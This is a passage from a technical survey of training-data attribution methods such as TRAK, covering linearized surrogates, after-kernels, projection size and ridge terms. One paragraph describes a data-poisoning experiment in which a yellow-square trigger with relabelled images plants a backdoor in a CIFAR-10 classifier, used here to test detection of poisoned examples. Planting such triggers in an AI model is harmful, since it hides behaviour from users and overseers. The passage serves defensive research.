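Ilyas and colleagues had already chosen a margin for empirical reasons. Correctness, meaning whether the network classifies an image correctly, is a poor output to attribute because over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were either right in all of their networks or wrong in all of them, which left no variation to explain. They also trained 200 networks on one fixed random subset and tested whether four candidate outputs were normally distributed across networks, as ordinary least squares ideally assumes. The margin was consistent with a normal distribution, but correctness, the probability of the correct class and the loss were not for almost every test image. They call the test a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good linear fit.

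Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, derived the error that remains with even the best linear datamodel. They wrote the model's output as a function of the training subset and split it into a constant, a part for each single example, a part for each pair, and so on. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-example parts, and its mean squared error is exactly the sum of the squared coefficients of the remaining parts.

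Suppose an output is 1 if at least one of two near-duplicate photographs is in the training set and 0 otherwise, and each photograph is included independently with probability one half. The best linear prediction is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each photograph present. It is off by 0.25 for every subset, so its squared error is a third of the output's variance. Every additive attribution method has at least this much mean squared error on this output, however well it estimates the individual scores.

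The choice of f can sometimes remove the interactions. Saunshi and colleagues considered a network whose probability of answering correctly is an S-shaped function of how many closely related training examples it has seen. Say there are ten such examples and each adds 2 to the log-odds, from −10 with none present to 10 with all of them:

| Related examples removed | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
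| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.99966 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing one example lowers the probability by about 0.0003, so adding up five single removals predicts a fall of 0.0014, but removing all five together lowers it by 0.5. One removal lowers the log-odds by 2 and five lower them by 10, so the sum is exact on that scale. Because this illustration assumes that effects add in log-odds, it shows how saturation could mislead an additive method but not how often real networks behave this way.

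Saunshi and colleagues also estimated the leftover error for 1,000 test examples, using the margin as the output. The error was below 10% of the output's mean square for almost half of them. The fit was much worse for examples near the decision boundary, which are often the ones a user wants explained. Part of this difference probably arises because the mean square includes the average margin, so a large average margin by itself tends to make the relative error small.

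The LDS is also less sensitive than squared error to how the output is scaled. In the ten-example case, log-odds and probability rank all the training subsets in the same order, so a rank correlation computed from one network per subset would be the same for both. Interactions that no rescaling of the output can remove, such as those between the near-duplicates, still lower the LDS.

### Outputs made of several predictions

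CLIP models learn to match images with captions. For each batch of n pairs, the model computes the similarity Sᵢⱼ between image i and caption j, and the loss adds two cross-entropies: one for picking the right caption for each image and one for picking the right image for each caption. Park and colleagues add the two corresponding log-odds:

f = −log Σ exp(Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢᵢ) − log Σ exp(Sⱼᵢ − Sᵢᵢ), with both sums over j ≠ i.

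The last line of the formula printed in the TRAK paper mistakenly includes j = i in the sums, so code that implements it as printed would compute the negative of the loss instead of the intended f.

Masked language modelling trains a model to fill in hidden parts of a text, as in "__ is the capital of France". The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicting each hidden token is a classification problem whose classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues define the model output f as the sum of the log-odds of the correct tokens over all hidden positions.

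With sums like these, the reduction to one logistic regression is no longer exact. If both CLIP log-odds are 0, their sum is 0 and the loss is 1.39. If one is 4 and the other −4, the sum is still 0 but the loss is 4.04. The loss depends on each prediction separately, and so does its gradient:

∇L = −Σ (1 − pₜ) ∇fₜ,

where t runs over the predictions. TRAK for language models instead adds up the gradients ∇fₜ with equal weight and multiplies the final score by one factor for the whole example, 1 minus the average probability.

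The difference can be large. In a ten-token sentence, a model might give nine tokens a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a surprising name, 0.1. If all ten gradients are equally long, the name has a weight of 0.9 in the loss gradient and the other nine tokens have 0.09 between them, so the name accounts for 91% of the total weight. With one factor per example, every token gets the same weight, and the name's share drops to 10%.

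### Loss or log-odds for language models

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of output affects results while developing TrackStar, an attribution method for large language models. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact, and scored the search by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. Moving the factor 1 − p from individual tokens to whole examples cut the score from 0.122 to 0.001.

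A small test can miss this failure. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 when finding the right sentences among 300 distractors, but 0.001 on the full collection. They attribute the drop mostly to the per-example factor and the lack of unit normalization.

The experiment compared three output functions, with the factor applied to each token. The last column of the results gives the average rise in the probability of the right answer after one extra training step on a sentence ranked in the top ten.

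| Output function | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct sentence in top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87% |
| Log-odds | 0.293 | 0.403 | 0.87% |
| Logit of the correct token | 0.288 | 0.388 | 0.71% |

The loss performed best, despite the argument against linearizing it, and TrackStar uses it. But its lead over the log-odds is tiny, probably because the first two rows use almost the same quantity. Multiplying each token's log-odds gradient by −(1 − p) gives the loss gradient exactly, so any difference must come from elsewhere in the calculation, most likely the curvature matrix. The comparison shows that weighting by token is essential, but it is weak evidence about which function is easier to linearize.

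More recent work removes the 1 − p factor. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that cross-entropy nearly erases the gradient of any token the model predicts confidently, even if that token states the fact being traced. At the logits, the length of the log-odds gradient is between 1 and √2 for any value of p, and the length of the loss gradient is that number times 1 − p.

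In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on invented facts so that it could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and misleading distractors, plain inner products of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds gradients instead of loss gradients for the training documents raised this to 35%. Also averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised it to 100%.

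That benchmark measures how well a method finds documents that state a fact, which need not be the documents that caused the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the traced facts fell by 8% using rankings from standard TRAK and by 40% using rankings from TRAK without the factor 1 − p.

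This conflicts with the CIFAR-2 result, where dropping the same factor lowered TRAK's LDS. Memorization may explain part of the difference, since the factor is close to zero for a memorized document even though the model might be unable to answer the question without that document. But image classifiers also fit most of their training data confidently, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. The kind of test may also matter, because overrating thousands of well-learned examples adds error to every sum in the LDS, while a removal test depends only on which documents reach the top of the list. Nobody seems to have separated these explanations, so for language models it makes sense to try scoring both with and without the factor.

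### A short guide

The output to attribute needs a useful gradient, which accuracy lacks because it stays constant and then jumps. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies grammar, where the model has to prefer "noticed themselves" to "noticed herself" after a plural subject. It replaces accuracy with a smooth margin m that is positive when the model prefers the grammatical sentence, and attributes log(1 + exp(−m)). When many sentence pairs are combined, this loss gives the most weight to pairs on which the model's preference is weak or wrong.

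Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have no correct-class probability and need other outputs. For the remaining cases, reasonable starting points are:

| Model or question | Output for the query | Gradient for each training example |
|---|---|---|
| Image or text classifier | Log-odds of the class in question | Log-odds of the label, with the factor 1 − p |
| Regression with squared error | The prediction | The prediction, times the residual |
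| CLIP | Sum of the two matching log-odds | The same sum |
| Masked language model | Sum of log-odds over the hidden tokens | Loss, summed over the hidden tokens |
| Language model, pretraining data | Loss on the answer tokens only | Loss, summed over all tokens |
| Language model fine-tuned on specific facts | Log-odds of the answer | Log-odds of each token without 1 − p, compared with the loss |
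| Preference between two sentences | Smooth margin | Loss, summed over all tokens |

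## When a linearized model stands in for the trained network

TRAK's linear model holds a network's final gradients fixed, but a real network's gradients usually change during training. TRAK's attribution scores are therefore only as accurate as the linear model's approximation of the network.

### Three kernels for one network

Suppose training moves the parameters down the loss in very small steps. Each training example pushes the parameters along its own gradient with force 1 − pᵢ, so the query's output changes at the rate

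df(z)/dt = Σ (1 − pᵢ) g(z)ᵀgᵢ.

The inner product g(z)ᵀgᵢ is the kernel at that moment, Kₜ(z, zᵢ). Adding up these changes over the whole run gives an exact account of the trained network:

final output = initial output + Σᵢ ∫ (1 − pᵢ(t)) Kₜ(z, zᵢ) dt.

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023), Engel, Wang and colleagues credit this equivalence to Domingos (2020) and Bell and colleagues (2023). Approximations replace the kernel, which changes during training, with a single fixed one. The theory of infinitely wide networks uses the kernel at initialization, K₀. TRAK uses the after-kernel, and Park and colleagues justify random projection by holding the gradients in this equation at their final values.

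The choice of where to linearize can matter a lot. Suppose a network has output θ₁θ₂x, and training moves its parameters from (1, 1) to (2, 2). For the input x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 4, and the kernel of that input with itself, θ₁² + θ₂², rises from 2 to 8. If the loss gradients with respect to the output had been the same throughout training but the kernel had stayed at its initial value, the output would have risen by 1.39 instead of 3. With the final kernel throughout, it would have risen by 5.55. Every kernel value in this network grows by the same factor, which cancels in TRAK's formula, but in larger networks training also changes which examples are similar under the kernel, and that doesn't cancel.

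Even the exact account does not show what would happen if an example were removed, because it only divides up the output of one training run. Without that example, the remaining examples would have kept larger gaps 1 − pᵢ and contributed more to the output. One of two near-duplicates can therefore have a large share of the sum even though deleting it would change little. TracIn approximates this sum, which may be one reason for its low LDS on CIFAR-2.

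### Why the final gradients can work anyway

A network can end up as a linear model in its final gradients without having trained as one. Suppose the loss includes weight decay of strength γ, which adds γ/2 times the squared length of θ. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

γθ* = Σ (1 − pᵢ)gᵢ.

The trained parameters are a weighted sum of the final gradients, whatever path training took to reach them. Now take a binary classifier with L layers, no bias terms, and ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all its parameters multiplies its logit by 2ᴸ, and for functions of this kind Euler's theorem gives g(z)ᵀθ* = L f(z; θ*). The two-parameter network θ₁θ₂x has L = 2. At (2, 3) with x = 1, its gradient is (3, 2), and the inner product with the parameters is 12, twice the output of 6. Combining the two equations gives

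f(z; θ*) = (1/γL) Σ (1 − pᵢ) g(z)ᵀgᵢ.

So this trained network is exactly a weighted sum of after-kernel similarities to its training examples. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Philip Long relies on a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a network trained to convergence is equivalent to a hard-margin support vector machine that uses the after-kernel. A hard-margin support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap.

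Retraining without some of the examples gives the network new parameters, and its gradients change with them. For attribution, TRAK also assumes that this change in the gradients is small, which the equations above don't guarantee.

### Refitting a linear model on the after-kernel

Long tested the after-kernel by training networks for up to 200 passes through the training data, extracting the kernel at several points, and fitting a hard-margin support vector machine with each kernel to the same data. The tasks were to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Most of the networks had about 100,000 parameters, and all results are averages over ten runs. For fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the after-kernel gave much lower test error than the kernel at initialization. The convolutional network's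 initial kernel was already good on the digits.

For much of training, the support vector machine was also more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, and the network caught up only at the end. Long interprets this to mean that the network learns useful features early and then spends most of its training fitting something close to a linear model on them. Training also made the convolutional networks' gradients more sensitive to swapping two opposite quarters of an image, so these features came to depend more on the image's overall layout.

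Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether one kernel could also explain how a network improves with more data. They trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images. They then refitted a linear model on the after-kernel, using either the network's n training images or n fresh ones, and in both cases its test error was close to the network's. The result with fresh images is encouraging for attribution because the features the network learned from one dataset also worked for another of the same size.

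They did not work equally well for other sizes. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from networks trained on up to about a million images and fitted each kernel to only 500. The more images the network had seen, the better its kernel performed. They then held each kernel fixed and measured how fast the test error fell with the number of images n, fitting a curve proportional to n to the power −β:

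| Model | β | Fall in error when the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 19% |
| Kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 12% |
| After-kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 7% |
| After-kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 6% |

The after-kernels probably improve slowest because they already contain much of what the network learned from its own images. No fixed kernel reproduced the network's improvement, since part of that improvement came from learning better features.

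This suggests that an after-kernel should predict the effect of deleting a few examples better than that of deleting half the dataset. TRAK partly avoids the problem by training its networks on random subsets, which usually contain half the data, as in the standard LDS test. When Park and colleagues used scores from half-size training sets to predict the outputs of networks trained on three quarters of the data, the scores were somewhat less accurate but still highly predictive.

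Long disagrees with Vyas and colleagues about when the kernel stops improving, which matters to anyone hoping to use early checkpoints. Long found that most of the improvement came in the first few epochs. Vyas and colleagues found steady improvement, on logarithmic scales, from about half an epoch until nearly the end of their 32-epoch run.

### Matching individual predictions

Two models can have the same test error while making different mistakes, so accuracy is a weak test of a surrogate for the network. Engel and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the network and its surrogate gave to the correct class of each test example. The surrogate was a linear classifier trained on the same data as the network, and its inputs were an example's kernel similarities to all the training examples.

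They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of test examples that both models rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.776 means that they agree on about 89% of pairs. Their main kernel adds up the gradient inner products for all the class logits and applies unit normalization. They tested an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and a language model, BERT-base, on judging whether English sentences are grammatical:

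| Kernel | τ, ResNet-18 | τ, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, normalized | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| Full gradients, not normalized | 0.658 | 0.5 |
| Projected to 10,240 numbers, normalized | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Projected gradient of the summed logits, normalized | 0.407 | 0.72 |
| Representations from several layers | 0.768 | 0.65 |
| Representation from the last hidden layer | 0.630 | 0.52 |

All six surrogates had test accuracies within about 0.6 percentage points of the network's, even the one with a τ of 0.407. Matching a network's test error, as in the experiments of Long and of Vyas and colleagues, is therefore much easier than matching its behaviour on individual examples.

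Projection greatly reduced computing time with little loss of agreement. On one A100, the full kernel took 389 hours for ResNet-18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base, while the projected kernel took 1.12 hours for ResNet-18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base. Engel and colleagues also compared individual kernel values before and after projection and found that the distribution of the differences fell off exponentially, so large errors were rare.

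In another experiment, they put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. The trained network then gave that label to any test image with a yellow square. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. The unnormalized full-gradient kernel had a τ of only 0.125 on the poisoned test images, yet its precision and recall were both above 99.9%, so a poor surrogate can evidently still find strongly related examples. The last-layer kernel failed, with a precision of 1.65%.

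None of these experiments retrained a network on different data. A surrogate may reproduce a network's predictions without depending on the training examples in the same way.

### All the gradients or only the last layer

Using only the last layer would make TRAK much simpler. The gradient of a logit with respect to the last layer's weights is that layer's input, which a single forward pass provides. Long found that this last-layer kernel closely approximated the after-kernel for the convolutional networks tested, but not for the fully connected networks trained on digit images.

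On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.413 for TRAK with full gradients and 0.120 with the last layer alone. This drop is much larger than the fall in τ from 0.776 to 0.630 for ResNet-18, although the networks and measures differ. Engel and colleagues suggest neural collapse as a plausible reason. Late in training, the last hidden layer tends to map all images of a class to nearly the same point. That point is enough to predict that an image shows a dog, but it is little help in identifying which dog photographs affected the prediction. Gradients from earlier layers still distinguish between the photographs.

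### Newer evidence from language models

Theory supports the linear approximation most strongly for fine-tuning, which usually changes a pretrained model only slightly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to linear, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Both linearize around the pretrained parameters, while TRAK linearizes around the final ones. If fine-tuning is nearly linear, the gradients barely change and the two kernels are almost the same. This supports using TRAK to attribute fine-tuning data but not pretraining data, because pretraining starts from random parameters and has to learn its features. Nobody seems to have refitted a linear model on the after-kernel of a recent large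 language model and compared it with the original model.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) tests a different kind of linearity, namely whether the effects of training tasks on a model's performance add up. It predicts performance from which tasks were included in training, and a nonlinear predictor correlated 25% better with leave-one-out results than earlier attribution methods did. The improvement was 18% on the language model Qwen3-8B. These gains suggest that task effects are not additive, but they don't show that the network is nonlinear in its parameters. Even logistic regression, which is linear in its parameters, responds non-additively to deletions.

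### How large the errors are in theory

Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*, calculated the error from each of TRAK's approximations. In the February preprint, they concluded that TRAK largely preserves the ranking of training examples. In the revised appendix, they make the narrower claim that TRAK can separate strong influences from weak ones but may not preserve their exact order or size.

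The theorems compare two extreme cases. In a related pair, the query is the training example itself. In an unrelated pair, the query is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let B be the length of the true parameter vector that generated the labels. In the simulations, B² equals the number of input features. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Related pair | Unrelated pair |
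|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearizing the model | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from taking one Newton step | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| TRAK score after projection | (k/D) × B²/n | √(k/D) × B/n |

Under these assumptions, the error from linearization can be as large as the influence itself, and more data does not reduce it in relative terms. Deleting one example from a large dataset barely moves the parameters, so the linear expansion of the output is accurate. The error comes from the Hessian, because the linearized model lacks the ∇²f term, which can be as large as the part that remains. Both parts grow with the dataset, so their ratio stays the same.

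Influence scores with large errors can still rank training examples well. If every score were 40% too small, for example, the order would not change. Tong and colleagues simulated three-class classification with 100 features and 200 parameters, deleting 100 training examples one at a time and refitting exactly. The linearized influences were visibly wrong in size, but their correlation with the true influences exceeded 0.95 for both related and unrelated pairs. The Newton step added little error. The observed error was about p/n² for p features, which is smaller than the theorem's bound.

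Projection shrinks the scores of related pairs more than those of unrelated pairs. Suppose the loss curves equally in all D directions. Projection keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in a random k-dimensional subspace. On average this part has a fraction k/D of the gradient's squared length, so a gradient's inner product with itself shrinks to k/D of its original value. Two unrelated gradients of length one have an inner product of about 1/√D before projection. Afterward, each has a length of about √(k/D) and the cosine between them is about 1/√k. Their inner product is then about (√k)/D, so it shrinks only to about √(k/D) of its original value.

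With D = 10,000 and k = 100, projection reduces the value for a related pair from 1 to 0.01 and the value for an unrelated pair from 0.01 to 0.001, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 10. In the theorem's notation, it falls from B to B√(k/D), so separating the two kinds of pair requires k to be much larger than D/B².

Averaging complete scores from M models with independent projections shrinks the unrelated scores by a further factor of √M while the related scores stay the same size, so only the product Mk has to be much larger than D/B². TRAK instead averages the gap 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages. The result differs from the average of the complete scores by the covariance between the two factors, and adding more models does not remove this difference. Tong and colleagues show that the difference distorts the size of the scores but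 still leaves the related and unrelated scores separated.

### How many of the top examples survive

Tong and colleagues also tested the approximations on CIFAR-10 with a classifier small enough to refit exactly. They reduced each image to 200 random features and trained a ten-class logistic regression with 1,800 parameters, which classified 38.7% of test images correctly. With more than two classes, the log-odds of the correct class are nonlinear in the parameters, so this model has a linearization error too. For 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by true influence and by each approximation. The numbers below are the average overlap between the two lists of top images:

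| Score | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized model, refitted exactly | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| With one Newton step instead | 0.750 | 0.788 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| Projected to k = 1,350 | 0.680 | 0.648 | 0.576 | 0.674 |
| Projected to k = 900 | 0.440 | 0.508 | 0.473 | 0.628 |
| Projected to k = 450 | 0.260 | 0.352 | 0.343 | 0.586 |
| Random order | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

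Linearization alone loses about a quarter of the top ten, and the Newton step adds no further loss. Keeping a quarter of the coordinates loses about two thirds of the top ten. The last column makes the methods look more accurate than they are, because a random order would get half of the top 50 right. The methods recover the exact order even less often. The linearized model ordered the top five correctly for only 6 of the 100 test images, and no method ordered the top ten correctly for any image.

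These results would be alarming for real uses of TRAK, which may keep one coordinate in 75,000, if the theorems' assumptions held there. The theorems assume more training examples than parameters, and curvature of similar strength in every direction. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 only 50,000 images, so most directions have no curvature without a ridge term. A random projection has less to preserve when only a few directions matter, and that case needs a different theory. Tong and colleagues sketch an extension with a ridge term and expect the same shrinkage factors under similar conditions, but their main results don't cover this case.

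The Newton step may also introduce more error in large models. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of deleting examples when the number of parameters is comparable to or larger than the number of examples, even for logistic regression.

### A test to run on your own network

A user can check the linear approximation before computing any attribution scores:

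1. Collect labelled examples that the network did not train on, and split them into two halves.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of every class logit and project all of them with the same random matrix. This gives a vector φ_c(z) for each class c.
3. On the first half, fit a softmax regression in which the logit of class c is uᵀφ_c(z). The vector u holds k weights shared by all classes. Add a ridge penalty, and choose its strength within this half.
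4. On the second half, compute the rank correlation between the surrogate's log-odds for the correct class and the network's.
5. Repeat the test with gradients from the untrained network. Also compute the correlation between the network and a second one trained with a different random seed.

Step 2 uses class logits because the log-odds of the correct class depend on the label, so their gradients would leak the label into the surrogate. The surrogate must also leave out the offset b(z) of the Taylor expansion because, as Vyas and colleagues point out, a model that starts from the network's own output matches the network trivially.

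If the surrogate agrees with the network about as well as a second network trained from a different seed does, linearization adds little error beyond seed noise. Engel and colleagues got τ between 0.74 and 0.80 with projected kernels, a rough guide to what to expect, although they fitted their surrogates to the training data. For a language model, computing a gradient for every vocabulary token would take too long, so the test has to use a few candidate answers.

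A surrogate can match the network's predictions without depending on the training data as the network does. A stricter test is to delete a group of training examples, refit the surrogate and retrain the network on the rest, and compare how their outputs change over many queries. The surrogate is refit exactly, so the result does not depend on the Newton step. If the surrogate predicts the network's changes well but the TRAK scores do not, the error comes from the later approximations. If the surrogate also predicts them poorly, repeating the test with a larger projection dimension k shows whether projection causes the error.

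## Choosing the projection size and the ridge term

A TRAK user has to choose the projection size k, and most later versions of the method add a ridge term λ. The score then becomes

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where I is the identity matrix. A larger k takes more storage and computation, but it does not always make the scores more accurate, and the best k depends on λ.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

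According to the lemma, if k is on the order of log(n)/ε², a random projection of a fixed set of n vectors to k coordinates very probably preserves all pairwise distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The required k does not depend on the number of parameters D. For 50,000 gradients and a 10% error in squared distances, a standard version of the bound gives a k of about 9,300. Inner products are also preserved, with an error of roughly ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths.

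Park and colleagues cite this guarantee to justify TRAK's projection. With the gradients held fixed, training depends on them only through their inner products. But the TRAK score also contains a matrix inverse, which can change a lot even when the projection barely changes the distances between gradients.

Suppose 50,000 training gradients have length one and are orthogonal. Leaving out the factor 1 − pᵢ, each example has a score of exactly 1 against itself before projection. Projecting the gradients to 10,000 coordinates is enough to keep all squared distances within about 10%, but the average self-score falls to 10,000/50,000 = 0.2, because the self-scores φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ always add up to the number of coordinates. Squeezing 50,000 directions into 10,000 gives each remaining direction about five times as much curvature, and the inverse divides by that curvature. Tong and colleagues' factor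 of k/D describes the same kind of shrinkage when examples outnumber parameters.

### How many coordinates an inverse needs

In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Pingbang Hu and colleagues worked out when projection preserves scores of this form. Let F be the curvature matrix and r its rank, the number of independent directions that the training gradients span. Without a ridge term, projection preserves the scores between all gradients in that span only if every nonzero gradient in the span stays nonzero after projection. If one projects to zero, its self-score becomes zero although its true self-score is positive, and multiplying by a constant cannot correct that.

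If the gradients span r dimensions, the projection size k must be at least r, because projecting to fewer dimensions always maps some nonzero vector in their span to zero. With a Gaussian projection matrix, k ≥ r is also enough for the scores to match the unprojected ones exactly. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the gradients are usually linearly independent, so r is about n, the number of training examples. A million training documents would therefore need about a million coordinates per gradient, so the projection would provide little compression.

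A ridge term relaxes this requirement. Hu and colleagues showed that k then depends on the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σ e/(e + λ),

where e runs over the eigenvalues of F. A direction with curvature far above λ counts as almost one full dimension, and a direction with curvature far below λ counts for almost nothing. For eigenvalues of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the contributions are:

| λ | e = 1 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | Effective dimension |
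|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 3.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 1.51 |

The rank is 4 in every row. The saving is small here because there are only four directions, but a real curvature matrix can have thousands of tiny eigenvalues.

The theorem divides the random matrix by √k, so that projection preserves squared lengths on average. If k is at least a constant times (d_λ + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ every pair of gradients g and g′ in the span satisfies

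|projected score − exact score| ≤ ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(g′ᵀF⁻¹g′).

"Exact" means the score with the same ridge term but no projection, and F⁻¹ inverts F only within the span. The proof has four steps:

1. Write each gradient as g = F^½y. The exact score becomes yᵀF(F + λI)⁻¹y′, and the projected score becomes yᵀG(G + λI)⁻¹y′ with G = F^½PPᵀF^½. It remains to compare the two matrices in the middle.
2. On average G equals F. Divide each direction by √(e + λ), so that the eigenvalues of F become e/(e + λ), which add up to d_λ.
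3. In these coordinates, G is a covariance matrix estimated from k random samples. A standard bound puts the estimation error at about √(d_λ/k), which is below ε/2 once k is a large enough multiple of d_λ/ε².
4. G + λI therefore lies between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2 times F + λI. Inverting both, and using A(A + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(A + λI)⁻¹, bounds the difference between the middle matrices by ε.

The ridge term helps because λ dominates both F + λI and G + λI where the curvature is low, so even a large relative error in F hardly changes the inverse there. Hu and colleagues also constructed curvature matrices for which a k well below d_λ/ε² produces errors of order ε, so the worst-case requirement for Gaussian projections can't be lowered.

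The guarantee is weak for gradients that lie mostly in low-curvature directions, because the allowed error depends on the scores without a ridge term. A gradient of length one along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 has a self-score of 1,000 without a ridge term and 91 with λ = 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows an error of 100, which is larger than the score with the ridge term.

### New queries and factorized projections

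The gradient of a new query can have a part that no combination of training gradients reproduces. This part is at right angles to every training gradient, so it has no effect on the exact score. Projection does not keep the angles exactly right, and the extra part then adds a spurious amount to the scores. Hu and colleagues call this leakage. With a ridge term, they bound it by

ε ‖g‖ ‖g′⊥‖ (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

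where g′⊥ is the extra part of the query's gradient and ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. Without a ridge term, the factor in brackets is one over the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which can be enormous. Both bounds again require k to be on the order of r/ε², plus a small amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. So for new queries, the theory does not bring the required k down to the effective dimension.

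Leakage seems less serious in practice. Hu and colleagues measured the errors for a logistic regression and a small network on MNIST and for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, each with 5,000 training and 500 held-out examples. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so at moderate λ the effective dimension was far below the maximum rank of 5,000. Once k reached roughly the effective dimension, the 95th percentile of the error began to fall as the main theorem predicts, and leakage also shrank quickly. These models are all small, and the eigenvalues of a large language model may fall at a different rate.

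Attribution methods for large models often use a factorized projection, which treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and shortens its rows and columns separately. If the two sides keep k_A and k_E coordinates, the total is k = k_A × k_E. Hu and colleagues analysed this projection for a curvature matrix that factors in the same way, into a matrix A for the layer's inputs and a matrix E for the gradients passed back to its outputs. Without a ridge term, each side needs at least as many coordinates as the rank of its matrix. With a ridge term λ, the number of coordinates each side needs is a multiple of its matrix's effective dimension divided by ε², where the effective dimension is computed with a ridge term of λ/‖E‖ for A and λ/‖A‖ for E.

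Multiplying the two sizes makes the total proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving the error bound therefore requires 16 times as many coordinates for a factorized projection, compared with four times as many for an ordinary one. Factorization is worthwhile only if its savings in computation and memory outweigh the larger k.

### Why TRAK works with too few coordinates

TRAK's original formula has no ridge term, and Park and colleagues used far fewer coordinates than training examples:

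| Training data | Examples | Projection size k | k as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 15,000 | 1.2% |
| Sentences for fact tracing | 1.56 million | 4,000 | 0.3% |

All of these projections are probably too small to meet the rank condition. But the condition only ensures a match with the unprojected score, which poorly predicts the effects of retraining without a ridge term. If F is the sum of the products gᵢgᵢᵀ and all n training gradients are linearly independent, gᵢᵀF⁻¹gⱼ is exactly zero for every pair of different training examples. This score implies that no training example would affect the network's output on any other, which can't be right for a network that generalizes.

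Park and colleagues varied the projection size k on CIFAR-2 with ensembles of 10 to 100 networks. The LDS first rose with k and then fell, and the best k was larger for larger ensembles. They suggested that projecting to fewer coordinates makes the inner products less accurate but also helps by regularizing the regression. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was apparently still rising with k at a few thousand coordinates. With 100 fully trained networks, it was 0.308 at k = 1,000 and 0.355 at k = 4,000.

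A case with two directions shows how projection can replace a ridge term. Let the eigenvalues be 1 and 0.01, so that the inverse multiplies the two directions by 1 and 100. Projecting onto one random direction (p₁, p₂) changes these multipliers to

p₁²/(p₁² + 0.01p₂²) and p₂²/(p₁² + 0.01p₂²),

along with a cross term that averages to zero. If p₁ and p₂ are independent standard normal numbers, the multipliers average 0.909 and 9.09. These are exactly 1/(1 + 0.1) and 1/(0.01 + 0.1), the values for an unprojected score with a ridge term of 0.1. At that ridge term the effective dimension is 0.909 + 0.091 = 1, which equals k.

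The match is only approximate in larger problems, but averaging over random projections still acts much like a ridge term with effective dimension k. When k is small, this implicit ridge term is strong and flattens real differences in curvature. Increasing k weakens it but increases noise in the low-curvature directions. TRAK draws a new random matrix for each network, so a larger ensemble averages out more of this noise, which is probably why a larger ensemble can use a larger k.

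On this account, adding an explicit ridge term should make a large k useful again, and Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that it does, in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. TRAK performed poorly with 8,192 coordinates and little or no ridge term, but with a tuned ridge term it had a better LDS at 8,192 coordinates than at smaller sizes. They concluded that an untuned ridge term explains the fall in Park and colleagues' experiments.

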